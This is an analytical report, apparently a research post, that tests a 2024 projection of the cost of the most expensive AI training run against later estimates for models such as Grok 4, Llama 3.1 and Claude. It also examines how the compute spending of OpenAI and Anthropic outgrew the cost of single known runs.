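Inflation matters less. The 2024 study's costs are in 2023 dollars, which Our World in Data's *Hardware and energy cost to train notable AI systems* (2024) describes as adjusted with the US consumer price index. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics (2026), that index was 337.5 in October 2026, about 11 percent above its 2023 average. A billion dollars in October 2026 was therefore worth about $900 million in 2023 dollars. Using current dollars brings the crossing forward by six weeks, to early October 2026.

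Inflation matters more for the 2023 report, whose costs are in 2020 dollars. Monthly inflation rates from the Bureau of Labor Statistics imply that prices rose about 18 percent between 2020 and 2023. Converting the naive route to 2023 dollars, which the 2024 study uses, moves its crossing less than two months earlier, to early June 2027. The adjusted route grows more slowly, so the same conversion moves its crossing four months earlier, from 2027 to about the start of October 2026.

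Counting experiments and staff as well as the final run has a much larger effect. The 2024 study puts total development compute at 1.2 to 4 times that of the final run, with a median of 2.2. If costs grow 2.4 times a year, including this compute brings the date forward by two and a half months at the low end, eleven months at the median and 19 months at the high end. With staff pay added, GPT-4's development cost comes to $140 million to $190 million, and a projection from that range reaches a billion dollars in the first half of 2025. If the final run made up the same share of development cost as it did for GPT-4, a model that cost a billion dollars to develop would have a final run of only $210 million to $290 million.

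The growth rate of 2.4 times a year describes the cost of final training runs. It is applied here to development cost because nobody has measured a trend for that. In the study, the hardware cost of development rose from $4 million for GPT-3 to $90 million for GPT-4, or about threefold a year. With only two models, this is at most a hint that development costs would cross a billion dollars even sooner.

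Acquisition cost gives the earliest date. GPT-4's hardware cost $800 million to buy, and the study found that acquisition costs grew by a factor of 2.5 a year. At that rate, the cost of the hardware behind the most expensive model would have passed a billion dollars in June 2023, almost three and a half years before the amortized date.

### Over four years and over ten

An error in the starting cost changes every projected cost by the same percentage, but an error in the growth rate compounds each year. The next table extends the projections to four and ten years after March 2023.

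| Starting cost | Growth per year | Cost in March 2027 | Cost in March 2033 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $40 million | 2.0 times | $640 million | $41 billion |
| $40 million | 2.4 times | $1.3 billion | $250 billion |
| $40 million | 2.9 times | $2.8 billion | $1.7 trillion |
| $40 million | 3.5 times | $6.0 billion | $11 trillion |
| $12 million | 2.4 times | $400 million | $76 billion |
| $160 million | 2.4 times | $5.3 billion | $1.0 trillion |

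The high and low ends of the starting-cost range differ by a factor of 13, however many years the projection covers. The effect of the growth rate compounds, because costs that grow 2.9 times a year gain a factor of 1.45 each year on costs that grow 2.0 times a year. That difference reaches a factor of 4.4 after four years, a little over 13 after seven, and 41 after ten, so the growth rate and the starting cost are equally important after about seven years.

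For a run costing $233 billion, the 1 percent of GDP that Cottier used as a limit, the growth interval gives dates from spring 2031 to autumn 2035. That spread is more than four years, compared with 19 months for a billion-dollar run. The starting-cost range still gives a spread of three years.

The billion-dollar target is only about four years from GPT-4, so a reliable account of the chips OpenAI used and what it paid for them would narrow the range of projected dates more than a better estimate of the trend. Forecasts for the 2030s depend much more on the growth rate, and Epoch AI has published two. Its dashboard's rate of 3.5 times per year is 1.46 times the older rate of 2.4, a gap about as wide as the 2024 study's interval. Switching between the two rates moves the projected date of the billion-dollar run by 13 months. A run in 2033 would cost about 1 percent of 2021 US GDP at the older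 rate and nearly half of it at the dashboard's rate.

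## Estimates for later models compared with the trend

The data behind the growth rate of 2.4 times a year end in 2023, so later models can be used to test the projection. The highest published estimate of training cost for any of them is Epoch AI's figure of $490 million for Grok 4, a language model that Elon Musk's company xAI released in July 2025. If GPT-4 cost $40 million, growth of 2.4 times a year would bring the cost to about $305 million by then, and the Grok 4 estimate is 1.6 times that. But GPT-4 cost about $80 million at cloud prices, which would grow to $610 million at the same rate, and the Grok 4 estimate is a fifth below that. Whether costs rose faster or slower than the trend therefore depends on which GPT-4 figure is the right comparison.

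### 246 million H100-hours

Epoch AI estimates that Grok 4 took 246 million H100-hours to train, or about 100 days on 100,000 H100s. It started from what it knew about the hardware for Grok 3, xAI's previous model, and assumed some scaling up for Grok 4. Most of the evidence is public statements by xAI, which Epoch AI describes as "often vague", and it warns of significant uncertainty about the chip-hours. Vague disclosure is a common problem. *AI Models*, the documentation of Epoch AI's model database, gives examples such as developers who report "months" of training or "trillions" of data points.

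The chip-hours are consistent with Epoch AI's figure for Grok 4's training compute, about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Dividing the compute by the chip-hours gives 2.0 × 10¹⁸ FLOP per H100-hour. This is between the roughly 1.4 × 10¹⁸ FLOP an hour that an H100 performs with 16-bit numbers and the roughly 2.5 × 10¹⁸ it performs with 8-bit numbers, at the utilization rates SemiAnalysis reported in 2024. The comparison only checks the arithmetic, because the chip-hour and compute figures rest on the same statements from xAI.

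Epoch AI then priced the chip-hours in two ways. One used a rental price of $1.90 to $2.20 per H100-hour, which gives a median cost of $490 million, or $1.99 an hour. The range is narrow because it covers only the uncertainty in the price. Rents have since moved outside that range. The same run would have cost $418 million at the one-year contract price SemiAnalysis reported for October 2025, and $578 million at the one it reported for March 2026.

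The other method starts from the purchase of the chips. Epoch AI used the pace of hardware improvement to estimate how long a GPU keeps its value, charged the run for its share of that time and added the electricity. It calculated the electricity much as the 2024 study did for GPT-4, but multiplied the H100's rated 700 watts by 2.03 for the other hardware and by 1.2 for cooling and power conversion. The result was 1.28 kilowatts per chip and about 310 gigawatt-hours for the whole run, which cost $25 million to $62 million at 8 to 20 cents a kilowatt-hour. The median total is again $490 million.

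The agreement is only weak evidence that $490 million is right, because any error in the chip-hours would affect both calculations equally. Such an error is plausible, since Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) estimates that training Grok 4 emitted 72,816 tons of carbon dioxide equivalent, about half of Epoch AI's estimate of 154,000 tons. The gap could instead come from a different assumption about how xAI generated its electricity. If it comes entirely from the chip-hours, the run cost only about $230 million, which is below both projections.

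### Comparing like with like

GPT-4 cost $78 million at cloud prices, about twice its amortized cost of $40 million, while the two methods give the same estimate for Grok 4. The cost therefore grew 2.9 times a year between the two models if measured from GPT-4's amortized cost, or 2.2 times a year if measured from its cloud-price cost. Comparing Grok 4's cloud-price cost with GPT-4's amortized cost would count the cloud company's margin as growth.

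In the 2024 study, training costs at cloud rental prices grew 2.5 times a year. At that rate, $78 million becomes about $650 million by July 2025. The estimate for Grok 4, also at rental prices, is a quarter lower.

The depreciation figures are harder to compare because Epoch AI did not price Grok 4 with the formula it had used for GPT-4, but that formula can be roughly applied to Grok 4. SemiAnalysis put the servers for 100,000 H100s at more than $4 billion, or $40,000 a chip, and the 2024 study's allowance for the network raises this to about $49,000. Under the formula, the chips would lose $445 million of value over 246 million chip-hours if they were new and $320 million if they were a year old. Electricity at 8 cents a kilowatt-hour adds $25 million. Grok 4 would then have cost between $350 million and $470 million, or 1.1 to 1.5 times the projected $305 million. The change of method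 therefore probably explains part of the amount by which Grok 4 exceeds the amortized trend line, and the rest is well within the error of the chip-hours estimate.

The projection is in 2023 dollars, and prices rose by roughly 6 percent between 2023 and mid-2025, so adjusting for inflation lowers the $490 million figure a little further, to about $460 million.

### Other published costs

Few other models released after GPT-4 have a cost estimate. For Llama 3.1 405B, the largest of Meta's Llama 3 models, two estimates differ by a factor of three. Smart AI Trends (2026), a blog that credits Stanford's 2025 *AI Index* and Epoch AI, gives $170 million, alongside $78 million for GPT-4 and $191 million for Gemini Ultra. The GPT-4 number is the familiar cloud-price figure, so the other two are almost certainly cloud-price costs as well, although the blog describes them as including research and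 development. But according to techyes' *Grok 4 was one of the most expensive AI models to train*, Epoch AI's figure for Grok 4 is more than nine times its estimate for Llama 3, which implies that the Llama 3 estimate is less than $55 million. The lower figure is more plausible given the hardware time required. Llama 3.1 405B took 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, or about 27 million H100-hours at 40 percent utilization, so a cost of $170 million would mean paying more than $6 per H100-hour.

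Epoch AI quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as saying that Claude 3.5 Sonnet cost "a few $10M's to train", and cites similar comments from Anthropic about Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

The table compares cloud-price costs with a trend that grows from $78 million by a factor of 2.5 a year, and all other costs with one that grows from $40 million by a factor of 2.4 a year.

| Model | Published | Method | Cost | Trend value |
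|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini Ultra | December 2023 | Amortized | $30 million | $76 million |
| Gemini Ultra | December 2023 | Cloud price | $191 million | $150 million |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | Company statement | Tens of millions | $120 million |
| Llama 3.1 405B | July 2024 | Epoch AI, probably amortized | Under $55 million | $130 million |
| Llama 3.1 405B | July 2024 | Cloud price | $170 million | $270 million |
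| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | Company statement | Tens of millions | $220 million |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | Depreciation | $490 million | $305 million |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | Rental price | $490 million | $650 million |

Most of these models were never candidates for the most expensive run of their time, so they predictably fall below a line drawn from the record holder. Gemini Ultra is a better test of the trend because, by cloud prices, it was the record holder at the end of 2023. From its $191 million to Grok 4's $490 million, the record grew by a factor of only 1.8 a year. This comparison is rough because it uses rental prices for Google's TPUs in 2023 and for H100s two years later.

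### From compute to dollars

Epoch AI has estimated training compute for many more models than it has estimated costs for. Its mid-2025 table of models trained with at least 10²⁵ FLOP has 33 entries. Grok 4's figures, $490 million for 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, give a rough rate of $98 million per 10²⁶ FLOP for estimating the other models' costs.

| Model | Published | Training compute (FLOP) | Epoch AI's confidence | Cost at Grok 4's rate | Trend value |
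|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | Low-precision | $37 million | $110 million |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | 3.6 × 10²⁵ | Low-precision | $35 million | $120 million |
| Llama 3.1 405B | July 2024 | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | High-precision | $37 million | $130 million |
| Grok 3 | February 2025 | 4.6 × 10²⁶ | High-precision | $450 million | $220 million |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | 6.4 × 10²⁵ | Low-precision | $63 million | $220 million |
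| Claude Opus 4 | May 2025 | 1.5 × 10²⁶ | Speculative | $150 million | $270 million |

The result for Claude 3.5 Sonnet agrees with Amodei's remark, and the two are independent because Epoch AI inferred the model's compute from its test scores. Claude 3.7 Sonnet would not provide an independent test, because Epoch AI derived its compute from Anthropic's statements about its cost. For Llama 3.1 405B, the exchange rate gives a cost about a third below the $55 million ceiling. The rate is likely to underestimate costs for older models, because their developers got less computing for their money.

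On these figures, xAI alone has kept the record above the amortized line. The jump came with Grok 3, which cost about twice the projected amount, and Grok 4 used less than 10% more compute than Grok 3. The next-largest estimate in the table, for Claude Opus 4, is little more than a guess. Epoch AI thinks the model took between 5 × 10²⁵ and 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP, or $49 million to $196 million, and even the top of that range is below the line. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 came out almost two years after GPT-4 with an estimated three times the compute, which is growth of only 1.8 times a year.

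Several of the low-precision figures come from a method that warrants some caution. When a developer discloses too little about a model, Epoch AI collects the model's scores on standard tests. For each test, it fits a curve relating score to training compute among models whose compute it knows, then uses the curve to estimate the compute that would produce the observed score. The final estimate is the median across all the tests. Epoch AI checked the method by withholding the compute of known models and estimating it, and the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. For Llama 3.1 405B, the method gave 2.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, while the true value was 3.8 × 10²⁵. For the Chinese model DeepSeek-V2, it gave more than four times the true value.

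### No known record since July 2025

Poleg's *The price of the frontier* charts the highest training cost to date from Epoch AI's database, in 2023 dollars and with hardware costs amortized. In July 2026 the record was roughly ten times the cost of GPT-4, or around $400 million, while the projection had passed $700 million. The compute record had not moved either, as Epoch AI still listed Grok 4 as the largest known training run during 2026, a year or more after its release.

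The 2024 projection reached $490 million, the estimate for Grok 4, in late January 2026. The most expensive known model was above the projection until then and has been below it since. By early December 2026 the projection was about $1.04 billion, a little over twice the Grok 4 estimate. The cloud-price projection was about $2.4 billion, almost five times the Grok 4 estimate.

By December 2026, the pause after Grok 4 had lasted 17 months, about half as long as the one after OpenAI Five. GPT-4 returned the record to the trend soon after the earlier pause, so a pause of this length is weak evidence that growth has slowed.

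### Anthropic's statement about 10²⁶ FLOP

In December 2026 Anthropic provided rare direct evidence that most of the Claude models it had released that year, including some that advanced the frontier of capabilities, each took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train.

Accounts differ on who made the statement and where. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) attributes it to a December 4 post by Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer. That post, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), is mainly about pretraining loss, a measure of how well a model predicts text before its developer trains it further for particular tasks. A Chinese news report, IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), attributes the figure to Sam McCandlish, another co-founder. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) says McCandlish made the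 point on the social network X at almost the same time as Kaplan's post. The accounts agree on the substance, and both men are senior figures at Anthropic.

At Grok 4's cost per FLOP, 10²⁶ FLOP of training costs $98 million. The projected cost of the most expensive model rose from about $460 million to more than $1 billion during 2026, so most of that year's Claude models cost at most a fifth of the projected figure, and those from late in the year cost at most about a tenth.

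The $98 million figure is approximate. On H100s at $2 an hour, with SemiAnalysis's utilization rates, 10²⁶ FLOP would cost about $140 million in 16-bit numbers and $80 million in 8-bit ones, and the format Anthropic used isn't given in the reports. Newer chips would lower the $98 million to about $66 million by mid-2026 if a dollar buys 1.49 times as much computing each year. Higher H100 rents would raise the $98 million to about $116 million at March 2026 prices. None of these adjustments would bring the cost of an ordinary Claude model close to a billion dollars.

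It is harder to tell what Anthropic counted. In *backslashN's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, backslashN (2026) reports a clarification that the figure includes the later stages of training as well as pretraining. But developers can also build a new model by training an older one further, or by using a larger model's outputs to teach a smaller one. Vladimir Nesov, who replied to backslashN, suspects that some recent Claude models were made in these ways. If so, part of their cost may have been spent on another model's run, and a cost per released model would leave that part out.

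### Slower growth or missing runs

The shortfall since January 2026 may have arisen because developers' largest runs are no longer growing at the earlier pace, or because developers have made larger runs that outsiders don't know about.

One argument for slower growth is that developers have found ways to improve their models besides larger training runs. Radar Digital reports that Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost the same pretraining loss, yet scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's internal index of capabilities. The gains came from reinforcement learning, in which a model practices tasks and its developer rewards good results. GPT-4.5 had a better pretraining loss than OpenAI's reasoning model o3 but scored lower on the same index, 137 to 149. According to IT之家, McCandlish credits many recent gains to better algorithms rather than more compute. A company that can improve its models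 this way has less reason to spend a billion dollars on one run. Stanford HAI found that OLMo 3.1 Think 32B, which comes from outside the largest labs, matched Grok 4 closely on several tests with almost 90 times fewer parameters.

Anthropic's statement is limited evidence of slower growth, because it covers most of the company's models, while the projection is for the single most expensive one. The line fitted to all frontier models was at about $2 million when GPT-4 came out and would have reached about $36 million by mid-2026, so a Claude model costing $60 million or $90 million would be above it. The statement is therefore compatible with the 2.4-times trend for a typical frontier model, and it doesn't show what the largest Claude model cost. Nesov makes a similar point about the word "most", and thinks that Mythos and Fable, two of Anthropic's largest models, probably took more than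 10²⁶ FLOP. The statement is also a poor guide to other companies' costs, since McCandlish said that Anthropic doesn't know how its competitors train but believes it is more efficient than they are.

There is good evidence that the public record lacks data on the models most likely to have been expensive to train. Eight of the 33 models in Epoch AI's mid-2025 table have no compute estimate. All eight come from OpenAI or Google, and they include o1, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Training compute for such models can't be estimated from test scores, because they do a lot of extra computation while answering, which raises their scores without additional training. The method also tends to overestimate compute for later models in general, because better algorithms let them score higher with the same amount of training compute. Stanford HAI reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose the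 training duration or dataset size of several of their most resource-intensive models. The research chapter of its 2026 report has sections on compute and emissions but none on training cost.

xAI's place at the top of the list may owe something to this. It said enough for Epoch AI to make an estimate, and the companies with comparable hardware mostly did not.

Companies also train models that they haven't released. Anthropic's December 2026 charts include three, from August, September and November, and 机器之心 reports a large drop in pretraining loss for the last of them. OpenAI had published a similar chart two weeks earlier with an unreleased model of its own. Strictly speaking, such models don't count against the 2024 projection until their developers announce them. The loss curves also don't show what the models cost. Radar Digital cites an estimate by the evaluation group METR that OpenAI's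 pretraining loss has fallen four to ten times faster since the start of 2026 than it did from 2022 to 2025. Much larger runs, better algorithms or better data could explain the faster decline.

The missing run would not have to be very large. At Grok 4's cost per unit of compute, the $1.04 billion projected for early December would buy about twice Grok 4's compute, or perhaps four times as much given the improvement in chips since Grok 4. *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* reports that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026 alone, so it could certainly have paid for such a run.

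A commenter on *My picture of the present in AI* thought it plausible that Mythos and another model, Spud, were the first large enough to make use of 10²⁷ FLOP. The commenter reasoned that training on 120 tokens per active parameter may make the best use of compute. By the usual formula of 6 FLOP per parameter per token, a 10²⁷ FLOP run would then need about 1.2 trillion active parameters. At Grok 4's cost per FLOP, it would cost $980 million, close to the projected $1 billion. Nesov's more recent working figure for Fable 5.0 is 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP, or about $290 million at the same rate, so Grok 4 would still hold the record.

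Neither figure comes from Anthropic, but the lower one currently seems more likely to be accurate because Nesov revised his estimates downward after the company's statement. That suggests slower growth, at least for Anthropic. Too little public information is available to choose between the two readings for OpenAI and Google. A run two to four times the size of Grok 4's at either company would bring the record back to the trend line.

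Nesov also expects a larger Anthropic model, whose pretraining the company has put off until January 2027, to take about 1.5 × 10²⁷ FLOP. That would cost $1.5 billion at Grok 4's cost per FLOP, or about $800 million if chips have kept improving at the pace Epoch AI measures. If he is right, Anthropic would start a run costing roughly a billion dollars within weeks of the date given by the 2024 projection, and release the model some months later.

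## Why company compute budgets grew faster than the known cost of single runs

Sacra, a firm that researches private companies, put Anthropic's compute and infrastructure expense for the third quarter of 2026 at $9.863 billion, enough to pay for a billion-dollar run with a little over nine days of spending. Josh You of Epoch AI compared this with $433 million in all of 2023 and found that Anthropic's spending was growing by a factor of about 4 a year, and OpenAI's by about 3. Both rates are above the factor of 2.4 a year that Cottier and colleagues measured for single runs, and the most expensive known run, Grok 4's, cost about $490 million. Most of the money therefore goes to something other than the final runs that outsiders know about. The most detailed evidence on where it goes concerns OpenAI in 2024.

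### OpenAI's $6.8 billion in 2024

OpenAI owned very little computing hardware in 2024, so its cloud bills cover nearly all the computing it used. Epoch AI took the totals from press reports, which gave $3 billion for training, $1.8 billion for inference (the computation that answers users' requests) and $1 billion for research. Because OpenAI's accounts spread the cost of research computing over several years, Epoch AI assumed two years and doubled the $1 billion to estimate what OpenAI spent in 2024. Epoch AI doesn't know how OpenAI distinguishes training from research, so it combined them into $5 billion of research and development (R&D).

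These totals come from documents that OpenAI showed investors in September 2024, so the figures for the last quarter of that year are projections. Epoch AI does not consider the totals completely reliable but finds them plausible, because OpenAI took in about $3.7 billion that year and reportedly lost a great deal of money.

OpenAI's accounts, as reported, don't separate final runs from experiments. Epoch AI estimated the split by first listing the models that OpenAI released or announced between the second quarter of 2024 and the first quarter of 2025, a window that allows for the delay between training and release. It then estimated the cost of the run that produced each released version, leaving out the smaller "derisking" runs that prepare for it. The rest of the $5 billion went to experiments, unreleased models and other research. This remainder comes from subtraction, so it includes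 any error in the other figures.

GPT-4.5 accounts for most of the estimated cost of the final runs. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI trained it on 40,000 to 100,000 H100s for 90 to 165 days, at $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour. The chip count is based partly on satellite images of a Microsoft site in Goodyear, Arizona. The geometric midpoints give 185 million H100-hours at $2.12, or about $390 million. For the other models, Epoch AI estimated compute and converted it to dollars. It put GPT-4o at 1 to 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and assumed that each reasoning model, such as o1, added 1 to 30 percent of the compute of the model it was built on. At the midpoints, with H100s at $2 an hour and 40 percent utilization, the other runs together cost about $65 million.

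| Use of compute | Cost in 2024 | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| Final run of GPT-4.5 | $390 million | 6 percent |
| Final runs of other released models | $65 million | 1 percent |
| Experiments, unreleased models and other R&D | $4.5 billion | 67 percent |
| Serving users | $1.8 billion | 26 percent |

The $390 million figure for GPT-4.5 is about six times the $63 million that Epoch AI's low-precision compute estimate implies at Grok 4's cost per FLOP. The higher figure deserves more weight because Epoch AI says it has better evidence about the cluster and the length of the run than about the number of FLOP. If the higher figure is right, OpenAI, like xAI, was keeping up with the trend in early 2025. The figure is about a sixth below the cloud-price projection from GPT-4, which had reached about $470 million when GPT-4.5 came out.

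The estimate is still rough, with an 80 percent interval of about $200 million to $750 million if the errors in the chip count, training days and price are independent. On the same assumptions, there is roughly a 3 percent chance that GPT-4.5 cost $1 billion or more to train at cloud prices.

### Eleven times the final runs, not four

The final runs of OpenAI's released models come to about $460 million, so its $5 billion of R&D compute cost about 11 times as much. Cottier and colleagues had assumed a factor of only 1.2 to 4, with a median of 2.2. At the median, final runs would have cost $2.3 billion, and even at a factor of 4, they would have cost $1.25 billion.

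Errors in the estimates could close this gap only if nearly all of them were in the same direction. With every input at the top of Epoch AI's range, the final runs cost about $1.7 billion and the ratio falls to 3. Epoch AI gave each input only a 10 percent chance of being above its range, so this combination is very unlikely. The guess about research accounting matters less, because the ratio is still almost 9 if OpenAI spent only the reported $1 billion on research.

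However, the two ratios differ somewhat in scope. The 2024 study's factor covers work toward a particular model. A company's R&D also includes research not tied to any one model, runs that failed or never led to a release, and early work on later models.

Timing also inflates the company-wide ratio. When spending triples every year, most of a given year's experiments are for models that will come out later, while the experiments behind that year's models were done on smaller budgets. If OpenAI did the experiments for its 2024 runs six months earlier on average, the ratio falls from 11 to about 7. If it did them a year earlier, the ratio is a little over 4, just outside the study's range.

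The factor of 1.2 to 4 may therefore still be about right for one model, but it is too low for estimating a lab's research budget from its released models, or the cost of those models from the budget. Patel's rough split of a leading lab's compute implies a ratio of 6. Dividing OpenAI's $5 billion by 2.2 to estimate the cost of its largest run would give a figure almost six times too high.

### Spending from 2022 to 2026

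OpenAI gave GPT-4 a much larger share of its budget than it later gave GPT-4.5. GPT-4's final run cost $63 million to $78 million at cloud prices, or 15 to 19 percent of the $416 million OpenAI expected to spend on computing and data in 2022. GPT-4.5 took about 6 percent of the 2024 total. Over those two years, OpenAI's budget grew about fourfold a year, while the cost of its largest known run grew 2.2 to 2.5 times a year. That growth in the cost of single runs is almost exactly what one would predict from the 2024 study.

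Epoch AI's *New AI Companies Data Hub* projected that OpenAI's cloud bill for 2025 would exceed $15 billion. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, has since testified that the company would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, which Epoch AI reports is triple the 2025 figure.

| Company | Period | Compute spending |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2022 | $416 million, including data (projected) |
| OpenAI | 2024 | $6.8 billion |
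| OpenAI | 2025 | About $17 billion |
| OpenAI | 2026 | $50 billion (planned) |
| Anthropic | 2023 | $433 million |
| Anthropic | 2025 | $6.8 billion |
| Anthropic | Third quarter of 2026, annualized | $39.5 billion |

Anthropic's 2025 total comes from Epoch AI, which again relied on press reports. The total is consistent with the company's own accounts, in which compute and infrastructure cost $4.381 billion in the first nine months of 2025. In the same months of 2026 they cost $18.808 billion, 4.3 times as much, which is close to the long-run rate that You found.

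Anthropic's and OpenAI's totals are not strictly comparable. Cloud companies such as Amazon and Microsoft also sell access to both developers' models. According to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation*, Anthropic pays for the compute behind those sales, but OpenAI did not before 2026. Anthropic's figures therefore include some serving costs that OpenAI's earlier figures leave out.

Part of Anthropic's recent increase also reflects higher prices. Its compute expense rose from about $5.6 billion in the second quarter of 2026 to $9.9 billion in the third. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports that about $5 billion of the third-quarter figure was for short-term compute. According to *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026), Anthropic said in its amended prospectus of November 2 that such compute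 "currently costs significantly more" than capacity under its multi-year deals. If the premium were 50 percent, Anthropic would have paid $1.7 billion more that quarter for the same amount of computing.

### Where the rest of the money goes

Serving users takes a growing part of the budget. It accounted for 26 percent of OpenAI's compute spending in 2024. According to Epoch AI, it accounted for 40 percent of Anthropic's in 2025, or $2.7 billion, compared with $4.1 billion for R&D. Companies with few paying customers spend a much smaller share on serving. The Chinese developer Z.ai, whose accounts became public when it listed its shares, spent $183 million on R&D compute and $9 million on serving in the first half of 2025.

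Anthropic's 2025 split between training and serving can't be applied to 2026. Serving cost about 60 cents per dollar of revenue in 2025. At that ratio, the $17 billion of revenue in the third quarter of 2026 would have required $10.2 billion of serving compute, more than Anthropic's entire compute expense. The company must now serve its models more cheaply relative to what it charges, but we can't calculate how much more cheaply from the total. Nolan's account of the prospectus gives neither a split between training and serving nor a cost for any model. Sacra notes that the compute line covers more than serving customers, so it can't be used to calculate a gross margin.

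Within R&D, companies have a reason to spend more on experiments as their researchers become more productive. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, sets this out with a formula from the researcher Ryan Greenblatt:

software progress ∝ labor^0.55 × R&D compute^0.45

If AI tools double what each researcher can do, progress with the same compute speeds up by a factor of 2^0.55, or 1.46. Each additional chip also becomes 1.46 times as useful, because there are more good ideas to test, and its usefulness returns to the old level only once the company has twice as much compute. The lab would therefore expand its experiments even if it had no plans for a larger final run. But this argument is about incentives and its exponents are assumptions, so it doesn't establish how much of Anthropic's extra spending went to expanding experiments.

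Reinforcement learning is harder to classify because it can be part of a final run or an experiment. The stage that produces a released model is part of that model's final run, and Epoch AI accounted for it in OpenAI's reasoning models. Testing different practice tasks and rewards beforehand is experimentation. A company may also train several models at once, each with its own final run, so total spending on final runs can rise even if the most expensive one costs the same as before.

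### A billion-dollar run was affordable

Company totals show whether a developer could have paid for a billion-dollar run. Anthropic could not have done so from its 2023 budget, since the run would have cost more than twice what it spent on compute that year. OpenAI could have paid for one in 2024, when a billion dollars was 15 percent of its compute spending, about the share that GPT-4's final run had taken in 2022. The same amount was 2 percent of what OpenAI planned to spend on compute in 2026.

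Anthropic has also had plenty of money. At the end of September 2026 it held $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit, according to Nolan. Over the previous nine months, its operations had brought in $6.6 billion more cash than they used, according to Sacra.

Developers also no longer have to pay for their hardware up front. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) describes how investors committed $34.5 billion of debt to a separate company that buys Google TPUs and leases them to Anthropic for five years. The chip designer Broadcom has promised to cover much of the investors' loss if Anthropic stops paying. Under the 2024 study's depreciation formula, a three-month run with an amortized cost of a billion dollars needs new hardware worth about $12.5 billion, so the debt would pay for almost three clusters of that size. But the hardware arrives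 in about 16 stages over more than a year, and Anthropic also needs it to serve customers.

Lack of money is therefore a poor explanation for why no billion-dollar run was known by late 2026. But the totals can't show whether developers chose smaller runs or kept a larger one secret. Suppose half of Anthropic's third-quarter spending went to R&D, or about $4.9 billion. Ten final runs of 10²⁶ FLOP each, more than most of its 2026 models used, would have cost about $980 million at Grok 4's cost per FLOP, a fifth of that budget. One billion-dollar run would have cost another fifth. Most of the R&D budget would have been left for experiments with or without the larger run.
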